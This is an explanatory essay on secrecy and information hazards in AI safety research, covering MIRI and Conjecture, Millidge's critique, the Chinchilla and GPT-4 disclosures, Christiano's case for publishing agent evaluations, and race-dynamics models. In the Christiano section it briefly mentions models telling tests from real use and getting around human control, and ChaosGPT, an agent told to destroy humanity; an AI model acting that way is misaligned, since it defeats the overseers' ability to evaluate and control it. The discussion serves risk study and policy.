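Conjecture and the interpretability researchers relied on people to recognise which of their own ideas were dangerous. Some who had worked under secrecy rules came to think that secrecy made people worse at this, because outsiders could not tell them that a hidden idea was old or wrong. Jessica Taylor, a researcher at MIRI from 2015 to 2017, raised the problem in 2019, when she questioned an organisation that would not give its reasons for expecting AGI soon. Four years later Beren Millidge, who had worked at Conjecture, made a similar complaint about secret techniques.

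### Who gains from short timelines

In "The AI Timelines Scam", an essay that Griffes (2019) linked to on the Effective Altruism Forum on 11 July 2019, Taylor described an unnamed AI organisation that thought AGI would probably arrive within 20 years. It kept many of its reasons secret because revealing them would help others build AGI sooner. When she told a colleague about this, he called it a really good lie, because nobody could disprove it.

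Taylor thought predictions of fast progress bring in money. The neuroscientist Henry Markram predicted in 2009 that his project would simulate a human brain by 2019, and the European Union gave it €1.3 billion. Fear of a rival can also bring in money. In 1982 Japan's government began a ten-year, $400 million effort to build intelligent computers, and American companies and the US Defense Department started large programmes partly in response. The New York Times reported in 1992 that the Japanese project had missed many of its goals, and that some American computer scientists privately admitted that colleagues had exaggerated the threat to win government money. In conversations about AI risk, people similarly told Taylor that DeepMind or China would soon build AGI carelessly, so a more careful group had to build it first, and that they had to discuss strategy in private.

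By "scam" she mostly meant motivated reasoning, not deliberate lying. She also said she wasn't certain that AGI was more than 20 years away. Several commenters thought the word unfair for honest but biased beliefs. One pointed out that most of the people he knew who pushed short timelines worked at nonprofits, not businesses. Others thought the bias favored long timelines, because many researchers feared that hype would end in another funding collapse, and famous ones such as Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun had said publicly that AGI was far off.

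Taylor's evidence included the hostile response to Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of deep learning. She quoted, among others, the AI professor Zachary Lipton, who replied that she had taken him slightly out of context and that he was considerably more sceptical than Marcus about AGI arriving soon. She apologised and added a note. The exchange weakens her claim that the field punished people for doubting short timelines, but it barely affects her complaint about secret reasons.

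Commenters discussing that complaint used the example of an imaginary researcher, Alice, who thinks a topic is dangerous. If someone publishes a weak argument that the danger is small, Alice can't correct it without revealing what she knows. The public debate may then favour the wrong side, but outsiders can't tell Alice from someone bluffing. One commenter suggested that a forecaster in her position publish her probabilities, say what share of her reasoning she is withholding, and explain the rest, such as how often similar predictions have come true. Another suggested using a go-between whom both sides trust.

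Both suggestions would give outsiders something to check, though even admitting to a secret reason can reveal information. A commenter gave the example of the US Space Shuttle, saying the official claim that it would save money was so obviously false that Soviet planners inferred a secret use and built a copy.

Because Taylor shared a preliminary document with the reasoning behind her own forecast, a commenter could see that one number explained most of his disagreement with her. She was 99 per cent sure that the number of lifetimes of experience needed to train a human-level AI would be more than 10,000 times the number of games of Go that AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, had needed. He put the chance at about 50 per cent. Neither could prove the other wrong, but they knew what they disagreed about. Outsiders could not examine the reasoning of the organisation in her essay in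 this way.

The optimists' forecast has since looked better than Taylor expected. Six years later, one participant returned to the thread to say they had been far too pessimistic about AI's practical importance, and that the optimists of 2019 had been right about the direction. That comment supports the forecast, but it doesn't show that the secret reasons were good, because people could have reached the same forecast from public trends in compute.

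### Taylor's account of MIRI

In October 2021, Taylor (2021) wrote in *My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR* that MIRI's leaders had come to expect AGI much sooner around 2017, and that the institute then became very secretive. (CFAR, the Center for Applied Rationality, is a closely connected group that ran workshops on reasoning.) She understood the rule to be that researchers shouldn't even ask one another what they were working on, because someone on a secret project might have to reveal that it existed. Instead, they were to describe their work to an executive, who could connect people with similar projects.

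She also disagreed with MIRI's leaders about when AGI would arrive, and said that people there tried hard to change her mind. They told her she was endangering the world by talking openly about AI, even in the abstract. When she wanted to write a blog post estimating when AI would arrive, someone discouraged her, saying that a real conversation about it among forum readers would bring AI sooner. She later published similar forecasting work and invited readers to judge how dangerous it was.

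Taylor found it hard to object to these limits because they also covered talking about the institution. Someone in the community told her that if she thought AGI was not near, she must think she reasoned better than Yudkowsky. Taylor added in an edit that Yudkowsky himself would reject that way of arguing. Without access to the secret work, she could judge it only by the standing of the people who believed in it.

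She had a psychotic break in October 2017, which she said involved psychedelic drugs, and spent one to two weeks in a psychiatric hospital. For over a year, people had encouraged her to take seriously the idea that a blog post about forecasting could destroy the world. She suggested it was unsurprising that she came to believe she could destroy everything herself. Her account doesn't show how much this pressure contributed, compared with the drugs and the other troubles she described. A psychiatrist in the comments blamed a different social circle around her, but admitted that he lacked hard evidence for all of his claims. Other commenters objected that nobody had compared the rate of mental illness around MIRI with the rate in similar groups, such as graduate students.

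Taylor's account is from before November 2018, when MIRI announced its nondisclosure policy and Soares reported that researchers thought more freely in private. The two accounts are compatible, because people who knew a project's secrets could speak freely with one another while colleagues who didn't know them lost a chance to learn and criticise.

### What her colleagues disputed

Soares replied that he believed Taylor was truthfully reporting her experiences as she recalled them, but he felt "misunderstood and/or misconstrued" in a few places. He said the two of them had regularly misunderstood each other before she left. Taylor thanked him and linked to his comment from her essay.

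A pseudonymous colleague who had overlapped with her for more than two years confirmed that MIRI's leaders had become convinced of shorter timelines, had tried to persuade the staff, and had begun to keep some research secret. He saw nothing sinister in this, since a team that may have little time left does better if everyone at least takes that possibility seriously. He remembered the secrecy as a response to competition between DeepMind and OpenAI more than to timelines. He didn't recall anyone forbidding him to know roughly what a colleague was doing, though he had sometimes been deliberately vague about whether he knew any secrets.

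In a longer exchange, Soares recalled that the demand for secrecy came from researchers who wanted to do closed work. By his account, they argued at length about whether a project could also hide its general direction or its list of members. He told them to come to him if they had trouble, so that they could get back to research. Taylor replied that she had been at a meeting where leadership announced the rule against asking, had complained about it, and thought MIRI might have changed it afterward. Nobody in the exchange produced a written version of the rule.

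Taylor had also understood Soares to say, in one conversation, that the pieces needed for AGI were already in published papers and that he knew which ones. Soares said he had remarked in exasperation that, for all anyone knew, the missing insights were already in print and only needed assembling. Taylor corrected her text. Some people at the institute did hold secrets, so a listener could easily mistake a hypothetical remark for a hint.

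One commenter thought critics were making too much of secrecy between colleagues, since people with government security clearances work under stricter rules. Clearance holders pass background checks and discuss classified work only in approved places, with colleagues who need to know. Their example shows that people can work this way for years, but not that a small group of theorists, who mainly need to find one another's mistakes, would benefit from it.

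Another reader asked whether anyone would defend the claim that a blog post about timelines could speed up AI. One person partly did. He thought that discussion of short timelines had influenced research on scaling laws, which had then encouraged OpenAI to build larger models, but he still judged public discussion worth the risk. He gave no evidence of this influence. A different commenter distinguished a bare forecast, which he thought harmless on LessWrong, from an explanation of how someone could build AGI. He thought an explanation might matter if it rested on an obscure line of research or gave new evidence for a known but unpopular one. By this standard, Taylor's proposed blog post would have been risky only if it included such an explanation.

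### Millidge's argument

When Millidge joined the field, he believed that researchers should keep dangerous ideas secret. By August 2023, having seen this in practice, he thought secrecy was justified only in exceptional circumstances. He would still have kept quiet about a new technique that trained models a hundred times faster, but he objected to how readily people in AI safety called their ideas dangerous.

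He argued that researchers can't easily tell from a description whether an idea will work. Many clever ideas in machine learning have failed on large models, and many unpromising ones have succeeded. People who worry about AI often don't want to test their ideas and lack the means to. Colleagues may also look down on them for doing so, because testing a way to make AI more powerful is itself capabilities research. Without a test, the person who had the idea doesn't learn whether it was dangerous.

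Someone who keeps an idea secret also has little reason to check whether it is new. Searching past papers thoroughly is tedious, and it seems pointless for an idea one has decided not to pursue. Millidge said he had often heard people describe an idea as extremely hazardous, then learned what it was and found that it had been published several years earlier with mixed results. Few people used the idea, so the person who rediscovered it hadn't heard of it. Such people came away thinking that powerful ideas were easy to find.

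An apparent gap in the literature can also be misleading. Journals rarely publish failures, so several doctoral students may have already tried and dropped a simple idea that seems untried. Millidge compared capabilities research to an efficient market, in which so many people are looking for improvements that few easy ones remain.

Hazard claims can also raise a person's standing. Someone who says he has an idea too dangerous to share implies that he is brilliant and responsible. His listeners can't show that the idea is worthless, and he faces no penalty if it is. Millidge noted that nobody can bet against a secret idea the way a trader can bet against a share he thinks is overpriced. He expected people to make too many such claims, some cynically but most sincerely. In an analogy he admitted was highly uncharitable, he described a party of socialist intellectuals who all have billion-dollar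 business ideas but are too principled to start the businesses.

Inside an organisation, access to secrets becomes a mark of rank, and the people with the most access usually decide what counts as secret. Leaders can then defend a decision by saying the reasons are too dangerous to explain. Millidge thought this encouraged groupthink even when everyone was honest. A dishonest leader could also use secrecy to keep employees from discussing his behaviour with one another, or to threaten anyone who spoke out.

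Millidge's last argument was that secrecy shut out newcomers. He thought that making AI safe would take many people building on one another's results, as most sciences have, and that safety researchers were already outnumbered by capabilities researchers who shared their work freely. If only a trusted circle could see the important results, the circle would soon have more than it could judge, and most people who might have contributed would never see them. Albert Einstein was a patent clerk when he transformed physics, and Millidge doubted he could have done so if professors at a few elite universities had kept the subject to themselves. In some cases, he said, worry about hazards even discouraged safety researchers from sharing papers that anyone could already download.

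Conjecture had acknowledged some of this in its own policy. It told staff that asking many people about their work helps a lot and that 99 per cent of ideas are valuable only because others can build on them, and it warned of duplicated projects. It accepted these losses because it feared a serious leak, but Millidge complained that people working under such rules lose the ability to tell which leaks would be serious.

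### His four tests and the replies

Millidge proposed that people should call an idea hazardous only if it has strong experimental evidence behind it, works on real systems at scale, and advances capabilities more than the median paper at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. It should also have no use for safety, and machine-learning researchers should not already know it reasonably well.

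Steven Byrnes, a safety researcher who studies how the brain works, agreed that people might be hiding too much, but thought the concept of an infohazard was sound. He thought people had to weigh the harms and benefits of secrecy in each case, and that this was very hard. He saw the four tests as a possible improvement where Millidge had worked, but not as a general rule.

Byrnes objected most to the requirement that an idea already work at scale, because if AGI needs a method quite unlike today's, early versions may perform badly for years. He imagined a world with modern aircraft but no rockets. The first rockets wouldn't fly until somebody invented rocket fuel, so anyone comparing them with aircraft would miss the progress. He thought the most hazardous AI work might be obscure theoretical neuroscience, since each step toward explaining the brain brings AGI closer without producing anything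 impressive by itself.

Byrnes also thought the decision depended on who was speaking and to whom. Someone has probably already proposed the method that will lead to AGI and been ignored. The same proposal from a famous researcher in a conference lecture, or with working code attached, could have a large effect. He would also ask whether capabilities researchers were likely to publish the idea anyway before AGI. If so, a safety researcher could leave it alone and work on something else, and would lose little if the idea turned out to be wrong.

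The hardest of Millidge's requirements to accept is that researchers may withhold an idea only if it has no use for safety. Findings about how networks work nearly always have some use for safety, so under a literal reading researchers could hardly ever withhold one, even if it made training far cheaper. Requiring tests at scale also has a practical drawback, because small safety groups often can't afford them and running them would mean showing the idea to more people.

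A made-up example shows why both men could be partly right. Suppose that 10 of every 1,000 promising ideas are dangerous, and that researchers flag 90 per cent of those but also 10 per cent of the harmless ones. They will hide 9 dangerous ideas and 99 harmless ones, so 11 out of 12 secrets are pointless. Hiding all 108 would still be worthwhile if publishing a dangerous idea did more than 11 times as much harm as publishing a harmless one did good. Millidge argues that researchers don't know the rate of false alarms and can't learn it, because they never test what they hide.

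Another commenter put the comparison in terms of time. Because there may be 10 to 100 times as many capabilities researchers as safety researchers, the commenter argued, someone with an untested idea should ask whether silence would delay capabilities by more months than the secrecy rules would delay safety work. This is a useful question, but answering it requires the same estimates of novelty and importance that Millidge thought secretive people get wrong.

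### Whether a few ideas drive progress

Some replies disputed Millidge's view of science as the work of many people. One commenter argued that fields such as quantum mechanics grew out of a few compact ideas, and that the thousands of people who then worked out the consequences had a more straightforward task that depended on those ideas. On this view, if AI has such ideas left to find, a small group could find one, and leaking it would let a much larger industry develop it.

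The main example was Claude Shannon, who founded information theory at Bell Labs, AT&T's research arm. Before him, engineers tended to assume that different kinds of message needed different equipment. Shannon showed that both a message source and a channel can be measured in bits. If the source produces information more slowly than the channel can carry it, a suitable code can transmit it with as few errors as the sender wants. A commenter contrasted this with the transistor, also invented at Bell Labs. Its inventors worried that a university laboratory would beat them to it, whereas nobody seemed close to Shannon's main results.

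A sceptic answered that Ralph Hartley had published on measuring information in 1928, when Shannon was 12, and that few people had needed Shannon's solution before the 1940s. A telegraph clerk who received "SLRINGTIME" could guess the right word from context, but one error can turn an encrypted message into nonsense. Shannon had worked on cryptography, so the sceptic thought he was one of the first people to meet the problem, and that somebody else would soon have solved it.

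They tested this on error-correcting codes. In 1950 Richard Hamming, who shared an office with Shannon, published a code that adds three check bits to every four bits of data. The three checks have eight possible outcomes, enough to show either that nothing is wrong or which one of the seven bits is wrong. Shannon's defender saw strong evidence of Shannon's influence in the fact that his officemate published the first efficient code within a few years. Another commenter replied that engineers could have sent the four bits twice, with one check bit for each copy. That takes 10 bits instead of 7, a difference that soon mattered little as electronics got cheaper. He also thought such codes were impractical before digital computers, which had only just arrived. The defender replied that nineteenth-century telegraph companies, with their slow and noisy Atlantic cables, would have gained from encoding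 messages by hand.

The defender had the stronger argument about Shannon, since nobody named a rival close to the same theory. But the example gives less support to secrecy. Shannon's result surprised other specialists, so a reviewer might not have recognised its importance beforehand. If Hamming's code did depend on Shannon's ideas, the example also shows what a field loses when a researcher can't talk to the person at the next desk. Millidge's criticism is strongest on the point that most people who think they have had an idea of that importance have not.

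Deep learning gives some support to each side. A commenter who favoured Millidge's view said that deep learning had surprised LessWrong because its progress came mostly from more compute and data, not from the theoretical insights the forum valued. But the scaling hypothesis is itself a compact idea with enormous consequences, even if it took a great deal of money and engineering to show how far it held.

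### What would settle it

Nearly all the evidence for the charge is testimony. Taylor wrote about MIRI several years after the events, and colleagues corrected some of her details while confirming that the secrecy existed. Millidge wrote from what he had seen and gave no examples of the rediscovered ideas. An essay on the Effective Altruism Forum made a similar complaint about people working to prevent engineered pandemics. This suggests the problem isn't unique to AI, but the essay was also one insider's opinion. Successful secrecy also leaves little trace, so the written accounts probably overrepresent the cases where it did harm.

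When a reader asked for examples, one commenter gave a second-hand one. He understood that people at Conjecture had come up with chain-of-thought prompting, in which a user asks a model to write out its reasoning before answering, and had decided it was hazardous. Papers describing the method appeared soon afterwards. If the story is right, secrecy delayed the method's publication very little, as Millidge would expect, but the people at Conjecture were right that it was powerful, since it worked very well.

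An organisation could produce much better evidence from its own records. It could list every idea it had withheld, with the date and the reason, and ask an outside expert to search for earlier publications. If most of the ideas were already in print when it withheld them, Millidge would be right about novelty. For the rest, the expert could record whether anyone had since made the idea work at scale and how long someone else took to publish it. The commenter who told Taylor's readers about his idea for computer-made music gave one such example. He had thought of applying image-processing methods to songs in about 2014, and the first similar paper he knew of appeared in 2018, though he could not say whether posting the idea would have led to one sooner.

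Such a study would have its own bias, because the organisation could safely release only ideas that had failed or that others had since published. The secrets still worth keeping would be missing, though an outsider who had promised confidentiality could count those secrets without describing them. No organisation seems to have published such a comparison by October 2026, but any that kept the written access lists Conjecture's rules required could start with those.

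## Whether discussion still did harm once the labs advertised scaling, 2022 to 2024

While safety researchers argued over which of their own ideas to hide, the largest AI companies published better evidence about scaling than any forum writer had. In 2022 DeepMind explained how to train better models with the same compute, and in 2023 OpenAI announced that it could predict some aspects of a large model's performance from much smaller models. After that, the case for asking bloggers to keep quiet about scaling depended on showing what they could add to what the labs had published.

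### What DeepMind and OpenAI made public

In March 2022 DeepMind published "Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models", which introduced the language model Chinchilla and corrected OpenAI's advice on how to spend compute. After training more than 400 models, the researchers concluded that model size and the amount of training text should grow in the same proportion. A developer with ten times as much compute should therefore make the model about three times as large and train it on about three times as much text. OpenAI had advised making the model about five times as large and using about twice as much text.

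DeepMind compared Chinchilla with its earlier model, Gopher. Gopher had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, while Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla took about as much compute to train as Gopher and did better on most tests. Training compute is roughly 6 × parameters × tokens, so at Chinchilla's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, OpenAI could have used GPT-3's compute to train a model with about 50 billion parameters on a trillion tokens, instead of one with 175 billion parameters on 300 billion tokens.

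Every developer who read the paper could use this advice at once, and the smaller models were cheaper to run. By Cottier's figures, following the advice would have cut the cost of GPT-3's final training run from $12 million to about $4 million. In *Publication Policies and Model-Sharing Decisions*, Wasil, Siegmann and colleagues think the paper may have increased the number of groups able to build powerful language models.

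In its March 2023 technical report on GPT-4, OpenAI withheld the model's size, hardware, training compute, data and training method, citing both competition and safety. But it reported that it had accurately predicted some aspects of GPT-4's performance from models trained with no more than a thousandth of the compute. These predictions covered the model's loss and the share of a set of programming problems it would solve. OpenAI added that some abilities remained hard to predict.

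Rival engineers could not copy GPT-4 from OpenAI's report on the model, but their executives could learn from it that a well-run laboratory can check a very expensive training run in advance. OpenAI also published scores that anyone could understand. For example, GPT-4 placed in the top tenth of candidates on a simulated bar exam, the test for American lawyers.

In a safety document that accompanied the report, OpenAI wrote that it worried about racing between companies and had asked expert forecasters how different ways of releasing GPT-4 would affect the race. They predicted that waiting another six months and announcing the model more quietly would reduce how much the release accelerated the race. OpenAI added that recent launches had shown that a quiet announcement has limited effect when people can try a new ability for themselves.

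### Estimating the marginal harm

Consider an essay from the summer of 2023 arguing that developers can keep improving language models by making them larger. It can speed up AI only through readers who build it or pay for it, and only through those who did not already believe the argument. Some of them would have come to believe it a few months later anyway, after the next product launch, so the essay affects their work only until then. A rough estimate of the harm is

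days of progress brought forward = share of the work affected × speed-up × days until those readers would have learned it anyway.

The same formula gives the gain for people who work on safety, including officials. The results are comparable because safety researchers lose a day of work if AGI arrives a day sooner. The figures in the table are guesses, chosen only to show how the estimate works.

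| | Developers and investors | Safety researchers and officials |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the group's work done by people who learn something new | 1% | 10% |
| How much faster that work goes | 5% | 5% |
| Days until they would have learned it anyway | 90 | 90 |
| Days gained | 0.045 (about one hour) | 0.45 (about 11 hours) |

On these guesses the essay does ten times as much good as harm. The speed-up and the delay are the same for both groups, so the result depends only on how many people in each group learn something new. If the essay were news to people who do 20 per cent of the developers' work, it would do twice as much harm as good. That figure might have been too low in the summer of 2020, when Gwern thought that OpenAI's competitors lacked any conviction about scaling, but after Chinchilla, ChatGPT and GPT-4 even 1 per cent may be too high.

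Publishing a new training method could still do harm by speeding up AI development. Nearly every developer learned something from DeepMind's Chinchilla paper. If it sped up 80 per cent of developers' work by 10 per cent, and someone else would have published the same finding 180 days later, publishing it brought AI progress forward by about two weeks. Safety researchers gained much less, since few of them were training large models.

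The formula is least reliable for rare events, such as a single reader who founds a company. If the essay had a one-in-a-thousand chance of inspiring a company that brought AGI forward by 100 days, this would add 0.1 days to the expected harm, which is more than twice the harm in the table but still less than the gain. Someone who thinks early warnings about AI led to the founding of DeepMind and OpenAI might use a much higher probability, but a founder in 2023 had many other reasons to start an AI company.

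The estimate also assumes that officials and safety researchers do something useful with what they learn, and that a day of safety work is worth the same whenever it happens. Christiano disputed the second assumption.

### Christiano's case for publishing tests of agents

Christiano wrote his July 2023 post at the request of ARC Evals, which wanted a public discussion of how much to reveal about its tests. The post was mainly about language-model agents, programs such as AutoGPT that have a language model break a goal into steps and carry them out. He expected published test results to increase investment in AI, perhaps especially in agents, but still supported publishing them.

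His guess that the benefits are five to ten times the harm depends on his view that written evidence mostly informs people outside the field. He thought such evidence would least affect those pushing hardest for faster progress.

Much of Christiano's argument concerns the value of understanding what models can do. Even careful developers can fail, he wrote, if they wrongly believe that a model cannot tell a test from real use or find a way around human control. Clear evidence also makes a reckless policy harder to defend. He thought that a realistic improvement in public understanding could cut the risk by tens of per cent. This benefit did not depend on his own view of AI, since Yudkowsky's accounts of disaster also tend to involve people badly underestimating a model. Christiano still expected Yudkowsky to oppose sharing.

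He also addressed the unilateralist's curse, agreeing that a small group should not act against the consensus about a risk. But he believed that most AI safety researchers supported sharing this kind of information, and said he would become more doubtful if he learned that most people in a relevant community opposed it. He did not cite a poll, so his claim about researchers' support was his impression of his colleagues.

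Christiano also claimed, more controversially, that faster progress on agents was neutral or perhaps good. One reason was that an agent built from steps people can read is easier to oversee than a larger model that does everything internally. If agents work well, developers can also reach a given level of ability with weaker underlying models.

His other reason was an overhang like the one Jones had feared. If companies spend billions on larger models and only millions on turning them into agents, somebody can later produce a sudden jump for little money. Christiano guessed that speeding up AI by one day through better agents would slow later progress by about half a day, because developers would already have made the easy improvements. He also guessed that a day of technical safety work would be worth about twice as much once AI systems were very powerful. By those guesses, the half day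 gained later would make up for the day lost, so he was unsure whether the acceleration was harmful at all.

Christiano thought the later slowdown could be anywhere from 0 to 0.9 days. With the same doubling, the net result ranges from losing a full day to gaining the equivalent of 0.8 days. He noted that the later slowdown must average zero across all kinds of AI progress, because speeding up everything by a day brings AGI a day closer. The argument therefore works only for neglected kinds of work, and would stop applying to agents once companies invested heavily in them. He strongly discouraged people from speeding up agents as a way of improving safety.

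Several commenters accepted Christiano's argument about understanding but doubted his argument about agents. One was much less sure than Christiano that faster agent progress was harmless, but agreed with all the main points about understanding and thought they were enough to justify publishing a good deal. This commenter still wanted testers to be very careful about anything that might reveal how to make models more capable. Christiano replied that either argument was sufficient by itself, and that he should probably have put the one about understanding first.

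Another commenter also thought that sharing information about capabilities was probably good overall, but expected developers to improve agents by rewarding them for results on complicated tasks. The commenter thought this training would produce systems that are hard to inspect and was among the worst ways for AI to develop. Christiano expected it to improve performance only marginally. DeepSeek's later work on R1 is evidence against that prediction, since rewarding correct answers made an early version far better at mathematics. But he was right that models would gain more and more from writing out their reasoning. His claim that agents are unusually safe looks weaker than it did in 2023, but his case for testing them does not depend on that claim.

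A third commenter applied the idea of marginal harm to the testers. Somebody had already built ChaosGPT, an agent instructed to destroy humanity. The commenter thought it was clearly good to test something similar under controlled conditions before releasing a new model, because members of the public would soon try it anyway, but not obviously good to build a much better version than they would have tried. A tester therefore has to predict what other people are about to do, as Joliot did in 1939.

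Publishing scores could also lead companies to compete for the best result on a test of dangerous abilities. One commenter raised this concern and suggested publishing only the best performance on each task, without naming the model. Someone replied that ARC Evals had published only how many agents completed each task, which also made models harder to compare. ARC Evals' report that summer on testing GPT-4 and Claude left out transcripts and details of the agents, and Christiano thought the organization should eventually share considerably more.

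Officials began to use this kind of information. Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds AI safety research, points to the May 2024 AI summit in Seoul, where a network of government AI safety institutes committed to sharing information about capability tests. Sixteen AI companies also signed safety commitments there. Under such commitments, a company takes stronger precautions when a model reaches a particular level of ability, so they work only if the tests are accurate. This supports Christiano's view that knowledge of capabilities drives policy, but it is weaker support for publishing everything, because the institutes could exchange results privately.

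### The people who still wanted silence

Leake's 2024 post asked people to stop publishing ideas and research about AI, partly in reply to the argument that a few more words make no difference. Leake argued that information can be partly public, so people should avoid spreading an idea further even when it is already mostly public. Hardly anyone pays attention to exactly the ideas that would help them most, so drawing attention to a published idea can still help a developer. Leake added that labelling the idea as dangerous does not help, since developers can infer from the label that it is powerful.

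This is Bostrom's attention hazard, and it is a good reason not to treat the marginal harm as zero. But Leake also thought that the size of the harm hardly matters, and that a writer should withhold any post that doesn't help alignment more than it helps people build more powerful systems, however small the effect. Any harm is reason enough to withhold a post that has no benefits, but if the post also informs officials or safety researchers, the writer has to weigh the size of the harm against the size of the benefit.

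Leake expected the comparison to favour silence nearly every time, arguing that people who work on alignment probably reason better than average and so are more likely to have the insights they need already. Publication would then mostly teach their opponents. Christiano, by contrast, believed that capability tests mostly inform people outside the industry. Neither had measured who learns what, and they were discussing partly different kinds of information. Leake's assumption is more plausible for an improvement to training than for a test result.

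One critic, a commenter called leogao, agreed that people should be careful but thought Leake underestimated how hard it is to find an idea that helps capabilities much. Leogao argued that most ideas fail, that developers ignore those without strong experiments or a respected researcher behind them, and that the valuable thing is knowing which ideas are correct. Leogao also thought that fear of discussing capabilities greatly harmed alignment research, and that safety researchers needed to understand how leading developers expect to reach AGI.

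Another critic argued that more than ten times as many people were working on capabilities as on safety, so if every safety researcher switched to capabilities, that work would speed up by less than 10 per cent, assuming that the two groups were equally able. If a ban on publishing halved the pace of safety work, then even if it also removed a full 10 per cent speed-up in capabilities, AGI would take only about a tenth longer to arrive. By then, safety researchers would have done about 55 per cent as much work as with open publication.

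Someone replied that reinforcement learning from human feedback, which safety researchers had helped develop, had benefited the industry far more than the number of safety researchers would suggest, because OpenAI used it to turn a text predictor into a useful product. The critic doubted this example, but agreed that the calculation would give a different result if safety researchers regularly made discoveries that helped companies much more than the companies' own research did.

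Leake was milder in the comments than in the post, explaining that the aim was to make people weigh the consequences instead of publishing by default. Leake also thought that publishing research on what goal to give an AI, as opposed to how to make it pursue that goal, tended to be good. Some commenters proposed private forums with encrypted posts or a record of who had read what, though others expected leaks from any group large enough to be useful. Wasil and colleagues recommended that laboratories keep findings in time-stamped private repositories and have a review board examine them for catastrophic risks. The time stamps would record who had made a discovery and when, as Szilard's friends had wanted the journals to do in 1939.

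In December 2023, Thane Ruthenis, who also writes about alignment, had made the narrower request that researchers keep a secret if the person who told them considered it hazardous, even if they disagreed. Ruthenis argued that alignment researchers disagree so much about how AI works that an idea one of them considers dangerous may seem trivial or absurd to another. If everyone repeats whatever they personally find harmless, the ideas that really are dangerous will leak too, since most people probably have the wrong picture of the risk, or people will confide only in those who already agree with them.

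This norm deals with a form of the unilateralist's curse, in which the listener least impressed by a secret is the one who reveals it. Ruthenis added an exception for anyone who already knew the idea or later worked it out independently. Without it, a stranger could forbid you to mention birds by telling you that they are a dangerous secret. With the exception, telling someone a secret does not make that person more likely to spread it. One commenter suggested that someone who would have found the idea alone a week later should have to keep quiet only for that week.

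Another commenter took the rule to mean that anyone who worried about a colleague's research could forbid others to discuss it. Ruthenis clarified that only the person who shared the secret has that right. Someone else called the policy good but pretty standard for any shared secret. Ruthenis mostly agreed, but said people may treat dangerous ideas differently. A personal secret belongs to the person who tells it, but listeners may see an idea's danger as a question of fact that they can judge for themselves.

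Ruthenis admitted that the exception is hard to apply honestly. A researcher who has heard an idea may unconsciously choose work that leads to it, then believe they discovered it independently. But the exception covers most discussion of scaling, because anyone who had read OpenAI's papers knew that larger models did better and was free to discuss it. The rule would therefore mainly have protected unpublished techniques.

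### What rivals learn about one another

A race can also become more dangerous without becoming faster, if developers take fewer precautions when they learn how close their rivals are. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) examines this with a simple mathematical model. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, μ, and then chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI.

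The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI succeeds. If the AI fails, there is a disaster, which is worth 0 to everyone. A team gets 1 if its own AI succeeds and 1 − *e* if a rival's does, where *e* is the enmity between them. At *e* = 1, a team thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

The table applies the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues to two teams. Precautions lower a team's score, so when every team knows the others' capabilities, the leading team's margin limits how many precautions it can take. If it leads the next team by Δ, it chooses a safety level of Δ/*e*, up to a maximum of 1. With *e* = 1 and a lead of 0.3, it accepts a 70 per cent chance of disaster.

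| Enmity *e* | Maximum capability μ | Risk if nobody knows any capability | Risk if each team knows only its own | Risk if all capabilities are public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

Risk is lowest in every row when teams know nothing. In the top row, a team that knows nothing and cuts its safety by one percentage point raises its chance of winning by half a point. But it also adds a full point of risk in the half of cases where it would have won anyway, so it gains nothing from the cut.

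The bottom row is an exception, because public knowledge is safer than private knowledge when enmity is low and capability matters little compared with risk-taking. A team that knows only that it is weak takes large risks in case its rival is stronger, but a team that can see a comfortable gap doesn't need to.

Armstrong and colleagues thought that the real situation in 2013 was close to one in which teams don't know their own capability. Organisations knew what staff and resources they had, but not how hard AI was or which approach would work. A scaling law supplies part of the missing knowledge, because a company can use it to work out how much capability its chips will produce. In the top row, the risk rises by 33 percentage points when a team learns its own capability, and by only about 8 more when it also learns its rival's. If the model is right, publishing scaling laws may have done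 more harm than publishing test scores. But OpenAI had already published scaling laws in January 2020, so a blogger who repeated them in 2023 told the leading companies nothing new about their own position.

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, came to a more favourable view of disclosure by adding luck. They modelled two states racing to build a dangerous military technology, with the same choice between safety and speed. Instead of giving victory to the state with the higher score for certain, they set the probability that state 1 wins at

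e^(*mk*₁) / (e^(*mk*₁) + e^(*mk*₂)),

where *k* is a state's capability minus its safety, the e being raised to a power is the mathematical constant 2.718, and *m* is the race's decisiveness. If *m* is 0, each state has an even chance whatever it does. As *m* grows without limit, the higher score always wins, as Armstrong and colleagues had assumed.

Suppose two equally capable states are bitter enemies and both take every precaution. Each has a 50 per cent chance of winning, so its expected payoff is 0.5. If *m* is 1 and one state cuts its safety to 0.9, its chance of winning rises only to 52.5 per cent. Its payoff falls to 0.9 × 0.525, or about 0.47, so it keeps its precautions. If *m* is 50, the same cut raises its chance of winning to 99 per cent and its payoff to about 0.89, so both states cut corners. By this formula, such states gain from cutting corners only when *m* is above 2.

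Emery-Xu, Park and Trager reported in a forum summary of the work that a race with low decisiveness is perfectly safe whatever the states know. As decisiveness rises, private knowledge is at first the most dangerous condition, because a state may wrongly believe it is behind. Public knowledge becomes the most dangerous only when decisiveness is high, because states that learn they are evenly matched then have a strong reason to drop their precautions. They concluded that revealing capabilities is probably better in the early, uncertain stages of a technology.

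They also questioned the assumption that only the winner's safety matters. If a losing developer can cause a disaster too, weaker states become more careful because their choices matter even if they lose. Leading states become less careful because they get less of the benefit of their own precautions. The second effect is stronger, so total risk rises.

Emery-Xu and colleagues noted that leading AI companies regularly published capabilities results and still invested significantly in safety, contrary to Armstrong's model. This is weak evidence, because nobody knows how much the companies would have invested if they had known less about one another. They also warned readers against relying heavily on any single model, including their own.

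Whether published test scores are hazardous therefore depends on how decisive the race to AGI is. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect low decisiveness when developers must search widely for an idea that works, and high decisiveness when a new technology improves on an existing one. Predictable scaling fits the second case better, since a company with more compute can expect a better model without much luck. People who are most convinced that scaling leads to AGI thus have more reason than sceptics to worry about close rivals reading one another's scores. However, companies have copied each other's advances within months, so a small lead may not decide much unless the first AGI gives its owner a lasting advantage, as both models assume.

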